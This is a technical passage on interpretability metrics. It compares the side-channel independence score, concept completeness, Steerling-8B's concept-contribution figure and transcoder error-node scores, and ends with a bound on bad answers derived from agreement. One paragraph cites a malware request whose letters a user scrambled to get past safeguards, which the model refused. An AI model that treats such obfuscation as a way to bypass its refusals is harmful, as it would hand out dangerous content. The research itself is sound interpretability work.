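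Debot and Marra's training procedure probably contributed to this. They prevented errors in the final answer from changing the concept predictions, because such changes can make a concept score stop measuring the concept it is named after. Errors in the answer could then change how the model processed the image only through the side channel. A side channel that learned to recognise the sum would have reduced the error directly, and nothing in the training discouraged this.

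### Training a model to need its side channel less

SIS regularisation adds a penalty for disagreement between the two modes. Training then minimises:

answer error + α · concept error + β · difference between the two modes

The last term compares the probabilities that the model assigns in each mode, because a count of changed answers would not vary smoothly enough for training. The weight β sets how strongly training discourages reliance on the side channel. Debot and Marra tried values of β from 0 to 5 and plotted each trained model's accuracy against its SIS.

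On the digit task, the penalty led the two models with neural networks to become highly accurate while using the side channel little, so they worked much like ordinary concept bottleneck models. The models with readable formulas were very accurate only when they depended fully on the side channel, and were very inaccurate when they didn't use it. A weighted sum of the digit concepts can't reliably pick out the correct total, for the same reason that it can't compute XOR. On CelebA, where the concepts are incomplete, the penalty let the researchers choose how much accuracy to give up for a higher SIS.

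Debot and Marra also replaced predicted concepts with their true values in random order and measured accuracy as the number of corrections grew. Models trained with the penalty gained more accuracy from these corrections, as one would expect if their answers depend more on the concepts. But a model can respond strongly to corrected concepts and still take a lot of information from its side channel.

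They also tested two existing ways to make a Concept Residual Model rely more on its concepts. One sets the entire side channel to zero at random during training, so that the model must sometimes predict without it. This raised SIS only as far as it could without lowering accuracy. The other trains the concept part to predict the answer on its own and adds the side channel's score to the result. This raised SIS only slightly.

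### The substitute value affects the score

Debot and Marra used different substitutes for the side channel depending on how they trained the model. In principle, they would average the model's predictions over the side-channel values of all training images, but that would be too slow when the side channel is a long vector. For models trained only for accuracy, they therefore used a single average vector. Models trained with the SIS penalty learned their own substitute during training.

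An average vector may be unlike anything the model received during training. Suppose a model has one concept c, which is 0 or 1, and one side-channel number z, which is −1 for half of the inputs and +1 for the other half, regardless of c. The model answers "yes" when c + z² is greater than 1.5. Since z² is always 1, the model answers "yes" exactly when the concept is present, and the side channel never affects the answer.

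The average of z is 0, a value that z never takes. If we replace z with this average, the sum is at most 1, so the model always answers "no". If the concept is present in half of the inputs, SIS is then 50%. Replacing z with +1 instead would leave every answer unchanged, and SIS would be 100%.

Some of the reported gain from SIS regularisation may therefore come from the better substitute. The substitute is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the penalty also changed the linear model's weights and its response to corrections. Researchers could separate the two effects by searching for the constant that gives the highest SIS for a finished model trained only for accuracy.

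The comparison with random zeroing has a similar difficulty. If Debot and Marra tested those models with an average vector too, the models were trained with zeros as the substitute but tested with a different one, which could have lowered their scores.

### Are the concepts complete, or does the model use them?

An older measure compares how much information the concepts hold with how much is available in total. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), define a concept completeness score:

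C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The numerator is how much the concepts c reduce uncertainty about the answer y. The denominator is how much the concepts and the input x together reduce it. The score is 1 when the list of concepts is complete in the sense defined earlier, and 0 when the concepts give no information about the answer.

Suppose a photograph shows one of four equally common bird species, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the species. Suppose also that the concepts narrow the choice to two equally likely species, which provides 1 bit, and that the photograph and the concepts together identify the species, which provides 2 bits. The completeness score is then 1 bit divided by 2 bits, or 1/2.

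Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real images, so Havasi and colleagues estimate them with a side-channel model. For the denominator, they compute the side channel from the input and measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. For the numerator, a small extra network predicts the side channel from the concepts alone, and the model uses this estimate to predict the answer.

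They tested the completeness score on the bird photographs and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts derived from vital signs. For example, severely low blood pressure adds 3 points and a mild fever adds 1. To imitate incomplete concept lists, they trained models with only some groups of concepts. As they added groups, the completeness score rose to 1 on both tasks.

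A score of 1 for the full lists follows partly from how the labels were made. The warning score is a sum of points for the concepts, and each bird species has its own fixed pattern of majority-vote labels. In both cases, the true concepts determine the answer, so the full lists would score 1 whatever the inputs contained.

On the birds, completeness reached 1 while the accuracy of predictions from the true concepts was still rising. Havasi and colleagues explain that a concept label can record something the photograph doesn't show, such as the colour of a hidden belly. Such a label helps identify the species but doesn't affect how much the photograph adds.

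Havasi and colleagues also present the score as a measure of how much a model relies on its side channel. Debot and Marra object that a model can take its whole answer from the side channel and still have a completeness score of 1. The earlier XOR model is an example. It puts no weight on its concepts and answers from two side-channel units alone, but the extra network can compute both units from the concepts, so the score's numerator and denominator are equal.

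If the four combinations of concepts are equally common, the XOR model's SIS is 50%. This is because the model gives the same answer in all four cases once the side-channel units are held constant, and that answer matches its default answer in two of them.

The completeness estimate can also be too high when the concept list is incomplete. If a model has learned to ignore its side channel, replacing the side channel with a guess changes nothing, and the estimated score is 1 however much information the concepts lack. This could happen after strong SIS regularisation. The estimate is therefore useful only if the side channel has learned the information missing from the concepts.

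The table gives the share of answers that stay the same with each possible substitute on the two small models, the one with z² and the XOR model.

| Substitute for the side channel | Model with z² | XOR model |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 50% | 50% |
| Zero | 50% | 50% |
| Best constant, found by learning | 100% | 50% |
| Value guessed from the concepts | 100% | 100% |

A learned constant removes the misleading result for the model with z² and still shows that the XOR model depends on unlabelled units, whereas a guess from the concepts hides that dependence. Debot and Marra considered using such a guess for bottleneck mode but rejected it because it puts a second neural network between the concepts and the answer. With that network in place, a person reading the XOR model's linear formula would see only weights on unlabelled units, even though every answer was computed from the concepts.

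This difference may explain why Havasi and colleagues view side channels more favourably. When an extra network guessed the side channel from the concepts, their models performed as well as models with no side channel, and they concluded that the side channel held exactly the information missing from the concepts. The test can't rule out that the side channel also held a second copy of the concepts, because the extra network could have reconstructed that copy.

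### Weights give a different picture from changed answers

In a linear model, we can also look at the weights directly, as Debot and Marra did for the Linear Residual Model's prediction of "young" on CelebA. They compared the most accurate version trained without the SIS penalty (84.94% accuracy) with the most accurate version trained with it (84.75%).

Without the penalty, many of the ten largest weights belonged to unlabelled side-channel units. Adding the penalty moved most of the total weight from the side channel to the concepts, and the largest weights then belonged to concepts such as gray hair. Accuracy fell by 0.19 percentage points, so the first model could have got most of the information it took from unlabelled units from the concepts instead.

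The total weight on the side channel is not a reliable measure of its influence, however. A weight's effect depends on the size of the number it multiplies, and on how much that number varies. Suppose a model has one concept c, which is 0 or 1, and one side-channel unit z, and it answers "yes" when this score is positive:

score = 1 · c + 2 · z − 6.5

If z is 3 for every input, the score is c − 0.5, so only the concept can change the answer, even though two-thirds of the total weight is still on the side channel. Replacing z with its average, which is also 3, gives an SIS of 100%. Replacing z with zero would make the model always answer "no", and SIS would fall to the share of inputs without the concept. The average is the better substitute in this case.

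A small weight can be just as misleading. If a side-channel unit varies between −100 and 100, a weight of 0.1 lets it move the score by up to 10 points in either direction, far more than the concept could. Side channels can also have many units (Debot and Marra tried 64, 128 and 256), and many small weights can add up to a large total even if the units' effects mostly cancel on any given image.

Multiplying each weight by its unit's value on a given input solves the problem of scale. The product is the unit's contribution to the score for that input, and the contributions add up to the total score, apart from any constant term. But the side channel's share of the contributions doesn't show how often it changes the answer.

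### A language model with a side channel

The models discussed so far have at most a few hundred concepts. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has published a figure for a much larger one, Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. According to *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model splits its internal representation into three pathways: one for about 33,000 known concepts, which have labels, one for about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which arose during training, and one for whatever remains. Guide Labs calls the third pathway the residual, and this report calls it a side channel.

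The company that developed the model says that concepts account for over 84% of the contribution to token scores on text held out of training. Because this figure is a share of contributions, it does not mean that 84% of the model's predictions would stay the same without the side channel.

Suppose the model is choosing between two words, and concepts and side channel contribute to their scores as follows.

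| Candidate word | From concepts | From side channel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "severe" | 8.4 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| "mild" | 8.8 | 0.4 | 9.2 |

The model gives "severe" the highest score, and 84% of that score comes from concepts. Without the side channel, "mild" would score highest. If most choices were like this one, removing the side channel could change most of the chosen words even though concepts supplied 84% of the scores. Removing it would rarely matter if the concepts usually left a wide gap between the best word and the next.

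In a test closer to SIS, Guide Labs also removed the side channel, measured performance on several standard language benchmarks, and reported only a small effect. This is better evidence than the 84% figure that the model can work without its side channel. But benchmark scores can stay similar while individual answers change, as happened in the example of the ten X-rays. Benchmarks also cover only some of what a language model does, and the side channel may matter more for other kinds of text.

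Both results depend on counting the discovered concepts as part of the explanation. The known concepts have labels such as "legal", "medical" or "apology", which apply to whole passages of the training text. Nobody specified what the discovered concepts should represent. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists some that people identified afterwards, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters. These resemble the features of a sparse dictionary, which also get their names after training. The discovered concepts would belong to the side channel under Debot and Marra's definition, because training did not tie them to a human meaning.

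An earlier version of the design shows how much this choice matters. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a model with only two pathways, one for known concepts and one for "unknown" concepts. Every output score is a sum of contributions from these concepts, so concepts account for 100% of it by construction.

During training, the unknown concepts had to reproduce what was left of the model's internal vector after subtracting the part that the known concepts explained:

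target for unknown concepts = internal vector − part explained by known concepts

This is close to the definition of an error term in a sparse dictionary. The main difference is that the model learns to predict this remainder and uses its prediction to choose words. The 100% figure therefore includes a pathway meant to hold what the labelled concepts left out.

A figure comparable to SIS would require a different test of Steerling-8B. Guide Labs could replace both the side channel and the discovered concepts with constants and count how often the model still chooses the same token. That would measure how much the model's predictions depend on the 33,000 concepts named before training.

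## How much of a language model's computation falls to error nodes?

A concept model has one side channel, so Debot and Marra could switch it off and count how many answers changed. Transcoders, by contrast, leave an error term for each token at every MLP layer. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 17 MLP layers, so a ten-token prompt has 170 error terms.

Researchers use four different measures of how much a transcoder leaves unexplained, and Ameisen and colleagues report three of them for their largest transcoder on this model. Its reconstruction error is about 11.5%. In one example graph, 39% of the influence on the output can't be traced back to the prompt through features. When they ran the model without any error terms, its top prediction differed from the original model's on half of the test prompts.

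| Measure | What researchers compare |
|---|---|
| Fraction of variance unexplained | The size of the error and how much the activation varies |
| Loss or answer agreement | Predictions with the true activations and with their reconstructions |
| Influence in the attribution graph | Paths that start at error nodes and paths that start at tokens |
| Error ablation | Performance on a task with and without chosen error terms |

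### A small error can have a large effect

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and a dictionary reconstructs it as (3.4, 3.7). The error is (−0.4, 0.3). Its squared length is 0.25, and the activation's is 25, so the error is 1% of the activation by this measure.

A later feature reads this activation with the weights (0.8, −0.6). Its input should be zero, but the reconstruction gives it 0.5:

- True activation: 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0
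- Reconstruction: 3.4 × 0.8 − 3.7 × 0.6 = 0.5

If the feature's threshold is 0.3, it is off in the original model and on when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

A different reconstruction, (3.3, 4.4), has an error of the same length. The feature's input is then 3.3 × 0.8 − 4.4 × 0.6 = 0, as it should be. Both reconstructions have an error of 1%, but only one changes what the later feature does. This is because the effect depends on the error's direction as well as its length, and the percentage measures only the length.

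Direction matters even more in a real model because its activations have thousands of dimensions. If a later feature's weight vector has length 1, an error pointing exactly along that vector changes the feature's input by the error's full length. An error in a random direction is spread over all d dimensions, so it typically changes the input by only the error's length divided by √d. In the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, where d is 3,584, that is about one sixtieth of the error's length.

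In *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological* (2024), Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors behave like random ones. He replaced GPT-2 Small's activations with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the true activations. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer.

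Later work weakened the conclusion that SAE errors are unusually harmful. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and Gurnee's random errors did not reflect this. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) used random directions that better matched real activations, and SAE errors no longer had an unusually large effect. An error's size alone is still a poor guide to its effect, since SAE errors do more damage than noise of the same size spread evenly across directions, though perhaps no more than other realistic changes of that size.

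### Error percentages depend on what they are measured against

Published error percentages don't all have the same denominator. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) divides the squared error by the average squared length of the activation. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) divides the squared error by the variance, which measures how far activations spread around their average.

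The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a number is 9 on half of the inputs and 11 on the other half, and its reconstruction is always off by 0.5. The squared error is 0.25. The first method divides this by the average squared value, 101, which gives an error of about 0.25%. The second divides it by the variance, 1, which gives 25%. A dictionary that always output the average, 10, would have an error of only about 1% by the first method, even though its output would be the same for both kinds of input.

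The percentage also depends on the text and the kind of activation. Der and colleagues trained one SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B's activations for single tokens and another on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn, then tested each SAE on both kinds.

| SAE trained on | Error on single tokens | Error on averaged turns |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 16.2% | 35.5% |
| Averaged turns | 179.9% | 9.7% |

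An error of 179.9% is worse than no reconstruction, because a dictionary that always output zero would have an error of 100%. Both SAEs have the same number of features and are allowed the same average number of active features. A low error therefore applies only to activations like those in the test.

Larger models can also be harder to reconstruct. Ameisen and colleagues measured a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost twice the 11.5% for the 18-layer model, even though the Haiku transcoder had three times as many features and an average of 235 active on each token, compared with 88. Part of the difference may arise because the Haiku transcoder also had to reconstruct activations on data from the later stages of the model's training.

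### Replacing activations with their reconstructions

A more direct test is to run the model on the reconstructions and see how its predictions change, for example by measuring the loss. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the average loss rises by 0.1, the probability of the correct token has typically fallen by about 10%, since e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905.

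In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices and compare this method with transcoders and other replacements. To make the comparison fair, they match the replacements by the rise in loss and compare the resulting circuits only if the losses of the full replacements differ by at most 0.001.

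This precaution matters because researchers often score a circuit against the replacement model they extracted it from. Suppose the replacement keeps 60% of the original model's performance on a task, and the circuit keeps 95% of the replacement's. The circuit then keeps only 57% of the original performance, but reporting only the 95% would make it look almost complete.

A small rise in loss at one layer doesn't guarantee a small rise for the whole model, because errors can build up from layer to layer. After replacing one matrix at a time, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and retrained the replacements' nonzero values to counteract this buildup.

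The 50% agreement for the 18-layer model was measured with every MLP replaced at once, without retraining the replacement to predict text. Ameisen and colleagues call this a hard test because one bad reconstruction can change the prediction. Their test also excluded confident predictions, which small errors are less likely to change, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

Answer agreement has the same weakness as SIS. A tiny error can reverse the order of two words with probabilities of 41% and 40%, which counts as a failure, while a drop in the top word's probability from 79% to 35% counts as a success if the word stays first. The loss would reflect the size of both changes, but neither the loss nor answer agreement would show which error terms caused them.

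### How to add up influence over many paths

An attribution graph can show where errors enter, because each error node has its own edges. An error node can affect the output directly or through a chain of features. Ameisen and colleagues measure its total influence by adding up its influence along all of these paths.

They first replace every edge with its absolute value, so that a negative effect counts as much as a positive one. They then divide each edge by the total of all edges entering the same node, so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. In the resulting matrix A, the entry A(t, s) is the share of target t's input that comes from source s.

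An example graph has one output, one feature, one token and two error nodes. The output takes 0.8 of its input from the feature and 0.2 from the first error node. The feature takes 0.5 of its input from the token and 0.5 from the second error node.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The path from the second error node through the feature to the output has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Multiplying A by itself calculates all two-step paths at once, A³ contains all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix B is the sum over paths of every length:

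B = A + A² + A³ + …

The sum ends after a limited number of terms, because edges run only forwards and no path can loop. There is also a shortcut that avoids calculating each power. Multiplying B by A shifts every term along by one, so AB = A² + A³ + … = B − A. Rearranging gives (I − A)B = A, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Therefore:

B = (I − A)⁻¹A = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

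The second step holds because A = I − (I − A). For the small graph, the output's row of B contains these values.

| Source | Direct influence | Influence through the feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.8 | none | 0.8 |
| First error node | 0.2 | none | 0.2 |
| Second error node | 0 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Token | 0 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.4 |

The totals add up to more than 1 because they count the feature's influence of 0.8 twice, once at the feature and once at the token and the second error node, where it originates. If we count only the nodes where paths begin, the token has 0.4 and the error nodes together have 0.6.

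We can also think of this as a random walk backwards from the output. At each node, the walker chooses an incoming edge with probability equal to that edge's share. The walk ends at the token 40% of the time and at an error node 60% of the time.

Real graphs usually contain several candidate next tokens, and each influence value is an average weighted by the candidates' probabilities. By default, *circuit-tracer* includes the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

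### Replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. In the small graph, it is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.40.

The completeness score instead looks at each node's immediate inputs. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe it as the fraction of incoming edges from explained sources, weighted by influence on the output. The output has a weight of 1 and gets 0.8 of its input from the feature. The feature has a weight of 0.8 and gets 0.5 of its input from the token. The score is therefore:

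completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 1.2 / 1.8 ≈ 0.67

The feature accounts for most of the output's immediate input, and completeness counts that share as explained even though half of the feature's own input is unexplained. The replacement score doesn't count the part of a path that follows an error node as explained.

The calculation above leaves out the token and the error nodes because they have no inputs to explain. If a program included them and treated them as fully explained, the same graph would score 2.2 / 2.8 ≈ 0.79. Completeness scores from two programs are therefore comparable only if both count the same nodes.

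Ameisen and colleagues list both scores beside two graphs for the same prompt, a line from a patent document that begins "Examiner interviews are available via" and continues with "telephone". One graph uses a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features, and the other uses a separate transcoder for each layer, with 10 million features in total.

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
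| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These values come from one prompt and may not be typical. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged both scores over 260 prompts. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most. Adding features also helped, but with diminishing returns.

The completeness scores in the table are nearly equal, so a node in either graph gets about a fifth of its input from unexplained sources. The replacement scores differ because the per-layer graph has longer paths, which give a backward trace more chances to reach an error node. If each step avoids error nodes with probability c, a path with L steps avoids them with probability c^L.

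On a different prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising the completeness scores in the table to these powers gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, while the actual replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The calculation is rough because it mixes two prompts and treats every step alike, but it suggests that path length accounts for most of the difference in replacement score.

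But shorter paths aren't always more accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaces this path with features in the first layer, because one of its features can write to many later layers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this removes repetition from the graph but gives the transcoder a different causal structure from the original model. If the original model strengthens its Copenhagen representation layer by layer, the cross-layer graph has a better replacement score partly because it omits steps that the model performs.

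### Simplifying a graph leaves more unexplained

A person can't read a graph with thousands of nodes, so researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues then recalculate the scores, counting the removed nodes as errors. The next table gives their results for another made-up acronym. The threshold is the share of total influence that the remaining nodes must cover.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
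|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, 30% of the weighted input to the remaining nodes comes from error terms or from features left out of the graph. Keeping more than four times as many nodes reduces this to 13%.

Even the nodes that survive pruning don't explain anything until someone works out what they represent, so Birardi and Paulo count a feature as explained only if it belongs to a named group. They studied how Google's open model Gemma-2-2B completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their graph contained 1,182 features.

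The researchers wrote a program that tests how each feature responds to related prompts and groups features with similar roles. The program placed 458 features in eight groups with names such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". For comparison, they used a public graph of the same prompt in which a person had placed 21 features in five groups.

| Features counted as explained | Completeness | Replacement |
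|---|---|---|
| 458 features, grouped by the program | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 21 features, grouped by a person | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With the human grouping, the explanation is much easier to read, but only 30% of the influence can be followed from the prompt to the output through named features. The remaining 70% includes features that somebody could still examine and name, as well as error nodes, which have no such features. The score for a labelled summary is lowered by both, while the score for a full graph is lowered only by the error nodes.

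Limited computing time also leaves some influence unexplained. Mazur and colleagues applied transcoders to image generators, mainly FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into a picture in four steps. Each of their graphs explains the activation of only one feature, such as one for a cat's eyes, at one step. Tracing every contributing feature would still take too long, so they examine the inputs of at most 1,000 nodes per graph. They assign the influence of unexamined features to "truncation-error" nodes, which they keep separate from the transcoder's errors.

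The pruning cut the number of nodes in the graphs by a factor of about 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of about ten. It raised the average relative error by about 4 percentage points. This increase measures what the graphs lose when simplified, not the share of influence that comes from reconstruction errors, because the pruning leaves those error nodes in place. It therefore can't be compared with a language model's replacement score.

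The image generator also shows how much the dictionary's design affects the errors. Mazur and colleagues tell each transcoder which noise-removal step it is processing. When they withheld this information but left the image generator unchanged, the transcoders for the text part of the model either had twice the reconstruction error or needed several times as many active features to avoid the increase.

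### Influence is not the same as importance

Influence scores use absolute values, so they don't account for contributions that cancel each other out. Suppose a feature receives +10 from one source, −9 from another and +1 from an error node. The absolute values add up to 20, so the error node's share is 5%. But the feature's input is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, and the error node supplies half of that. If the feature's threshold is 1.5, the feature would be inactive without the error node.

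A replacement score can overstate the importance of errors as well as understate it. If two error nodes contribute +5 and −5 to a feature, they count as 10 units of influence, but removing both would leave the feature's input unchanged.

The scores also don't distinguish between influence that favors one answer over others and influence that supports several answers equally. When Qwen-3 models chose between "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen measured the share of influence that passed through features for the planned word, such as "accountant". The share was small, even though switching those features off made a correct "an" less likely. Much of the remaining influence probably passes through features that make both articles more likely because the sentence needs one. An error node with a small share could also affect a close choice between two words.

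Average scores can hide prompts on which error nodes dominate. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware in which the user scrambled the letters and capitals to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused, and its graph shows active refusal-related features where the answer begins. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request as harmful.

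They say this may not be surprising, because the text is so unlike the transcoder's usual input. But investigators would want to understand this kind of prompt, and good scores on ordinary text are little evidence of how well the transcoder handles it.

The share of influence from error nodes varies between prompts, so it may also be a useful signal. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the total and average influence of error nodes, among other statistics, to look for mistakes in a model's reasoning. The paper calls error nodes "residual stream" nodes, another example of the confusing terminology described earlier.

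### What happens when researchers remove the errors

To test the importance of error terms directly, researchers ablate them by setting chosen terms to zero or to their average, then measure how the model's behaviour changes. Setting every error term to zero and letting the model run gives the same result as replacing all the activations with their reconstructions. Researchers can also remove the errors in only one part of the model or study their effect on only one task.

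Marks and colleagues did this for the circuits they found in small language models. In the subject–verb task, they measured m, how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form. To test a circuit C, they replaced every feature and error term outside it with its average value. They then calculated its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m with C − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged)

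If the full model has a preference of 5, the fully averaged model has 1, and the circuit has 4, the circuit's faithfulness is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75.

When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms of the SAEs on the residual stream, performance fell severely, and even large circuits could not match the full model. Removing the error terms for attention and MLP outputs lowered performance less.

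This is plausible because an SAE on the residual stream has to reconstruct everything that earlier layers have passed on, while an SAE on an MLP's output only has to reconstruct that layer's contribution and leaves the rest of the stream intact. The vectors may also differ in size. For example, if the stream vector has a length of 20 and the MLP's output has a length of 4, a squared error of 10% in each reconstruction means an error of length 6.3 in the stream and 1.3 in the MLP's output, approximately.

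The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues leave errors only in MLP outputs, where Marks and colleagues found that ablating the errors did less damage. But those ablation results don't carry over directly, because Marks and colleagues used SAEs. Transcoders predict an MLP's output from its input, so their errors may be different.

The value used to replace an error term matters, as it did for side channels. Suppose an error term is the same vector on every input. It carries no information about the input, but later layers were trained with it present, so setting it to zero could disrupt them. Replacing it with its average would change nothing. Yan and colleagues mainly use averages when they ablate parts of a circuit, then repeat some tests with zeros to check that their conclusions don't depend on the choice.

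Removing error nodes one at a time can also underestimate their importance. Suppose a feature is active when its input exceeds 1, and its only inputs are two error nodes that contribute 2 each. If a researcher removes either node, the input is still 2 and the feature stays active. Removing both turns it off. Testing each node separately would therefore make both seem unimportant, even though the feature needs at least one of them.

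Testing every combination of nodes would take too long, so researchers need influence scores to decide which nodes to test. Ameisen and colleagues checked these scores by removing each feature in turn on 20 prompts. A feature's influence predicted the change in the model's output better than its activation strength or its direct edges to the output did. They did not remove error nodes, so the test does not show whether the scores work equally well for them.

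## Can the two shares be compared, and what do they guarantee?

SIS and the replacement score measure different things, so a concept model with an SIS of 60% and an attribution graph with a replacement score of 0.61 are not necessarily about equally well explained. SIS is a share of inputs, the replacement score is a share of influence within a graph, and variance explained (100% minus the fraction of variance unexplained) is a share of squared distance. None of these measures can be converted into another, because one model can do better than a second on one measure and worse on another.

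### Three measures can rank two models differently

Two very small models show how this happens. Each adds an explained part to a remainder and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. Model A receives four equally common inputs, and model B receives two.

| Model | Explained part | Remainder | Total | Answer | Answer without the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | yes | yes |
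| A | −10 | 0 | −10 | no | no |
| A | −1 | 2 | 1 | yes | no |
| A | 1 | −2 | −1 | no | yes |
| B | 6 | −4 | 2 | yes | yes |
| B | −6 | 4 | −2 | no | no |

We can now calculate all three kinds of share. For the influence share, we divide the absolute size of the explained part by the sum of both parts' absolute sizes, then average over inputs.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that stay the same | 50% | 100% |
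| Influence from the explained part | 67% | 60% |
| Variance explained | 96% | −300% |

Model A's remainder is small on average but determines the answer in every close case. Model B's remainder is larger than the total, so the variance explained is negative, yet removing that remainder never changes an answer.

The measures differ in several other ways, which the next table lists.

| | SIS | Replacement score | Variance explained |
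|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Inputs | Influence along paths | Squared distance |
| Baseline | The side channel held constant | All influence that starts at tokens or error nodes | Always guessing the average activation |
| Usual inputs | Test images | Selected prompts | Tokens from ordinary text |
| Opposite effects | Cancel | Add up | Add up |
| Errors from earlier layers | None, because the side channel enters once | Held at recorded values | Left out, because each layer gets true activations |

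The last row matters most for language models. Neither the replacement score nor variance explained shows what happens when an error in one layer changes the input to the next.

### How often does the answer change without the remainder?

The closest thing to a common measure is the share of answers that stay the same when the remainder is removed. SIS is one such measure. For a language model, the equivalent is next-token agreement between the original and replacement models, which was 50% for the largest transcoder Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model.

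The local replacement model includes error terms, so it always matches the original model. Agreement therefore has to be measured on the version without error terms, which Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the full replacement model.

Even these two shares should be compared with care, because SIS can be high by chance when one answer is very common. Two unrelated sets of answers that are each 90% "not severe" would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of patients. A language model predicts one of many thousands of tokens, so chance matches are much rarer, and 50% agreement is stronger evidence than an SIS of 50% on a yes-or-no task.

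The choice of prompts has the opposite effect. The test of the 18-layer model excluded confident predictions, but Debot and Marra computed SIS without excluding easy images. Excluding them would probably lower a concept model's SIS, because a side channel can more easily change a close decision.

Removing the side channel also leaves the concept scores unchanged, whereas removing the error terms can switch later features on or off. Next-token agreement therefore tests whether the features alone can reproduce the computation through the whole network, a harder task than combining a fixed list of concepts once.

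The side channel is also replaced with an average or a learned constant, whereas each error term is set to zero. SIS regularisation can prepare a concept model to work without its side channel, but the language model was not trained to work without its error terms.

None of the studies described so far measured both shares on one model. Debot and Marra tested only image models and suggest language as future work. A language model with a side channel, such as Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, would allow a direct comparison. Researchers could first hold its side channel constant and count the changed tokens, then restore the side channel, replace the MLPs with transcoders and count again on the same text. The two results would have the same unit, inputs and chance level, but the explained parts would be named concepts in one case and learned features in the other.

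High agreement would not show that the explanation describes the right mechanism. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* tests this with a small artificial model whose true circuit is known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that behaved the same way, and common sparsity penalties encouraged the change. The post's evidence from real language models is preliminary.

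### What a share of unchanged answers guarantees

Agreement limits how differently the full model can behave from its explained-only version. Let s be the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer. Suppose we have also decided which answers count as bad, for example telling a patient with severe arthritis that nothing is wrong.

We can split the full model's bad answers into two groups:

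P(full model bad) = P(full model bad, answers the same) + P(full model bad, answers different)

If the answers are the same, the explained-only version gives the bad answer too, so this group can't be larger than that version's own rate of bad answers. The other group can't be larger than the share of inputs on which the answers differ, which is 1 − s. Therefore:

P(full model bad) ≤ P(explained-only version bad) + (1 − s)

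If s = 0.95 and the explained-only version never gives a bad answer, the full model could still give one on 5% of inputs. At a million requests a day, that is up to 50,000 bad answers.

Nobody can tighten this limit without more information, because every disagreement might be a bad answer. A side channel that caused harm on exactly 5% of inputs and otherwise changed nothing would reach it. For the 18-layer model, which has 50% agreement, the limit is 50 percentage points, and it applies only to prompts like those in the test.

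Neither a replacement score of 0.95 nor 95% explained variance gives such a limit. In model A, the explained part accounts for 96% of the variance, but removing the remainder changes half of the answers.

The limit also depends on the true value of s, which researchers estimate from a sample. Suppose the versions agree on 95% of 1,000 test inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can be 95% confident that s is at least 91.1%, so the limit rises from 5% to 8.9%. Even if they agree on all 1,000 inputs, a disagreement rate of about 0.3% remains plausible. To lower that rate to one in a million, researchers would need about three million independent test inputs with no disagreements.

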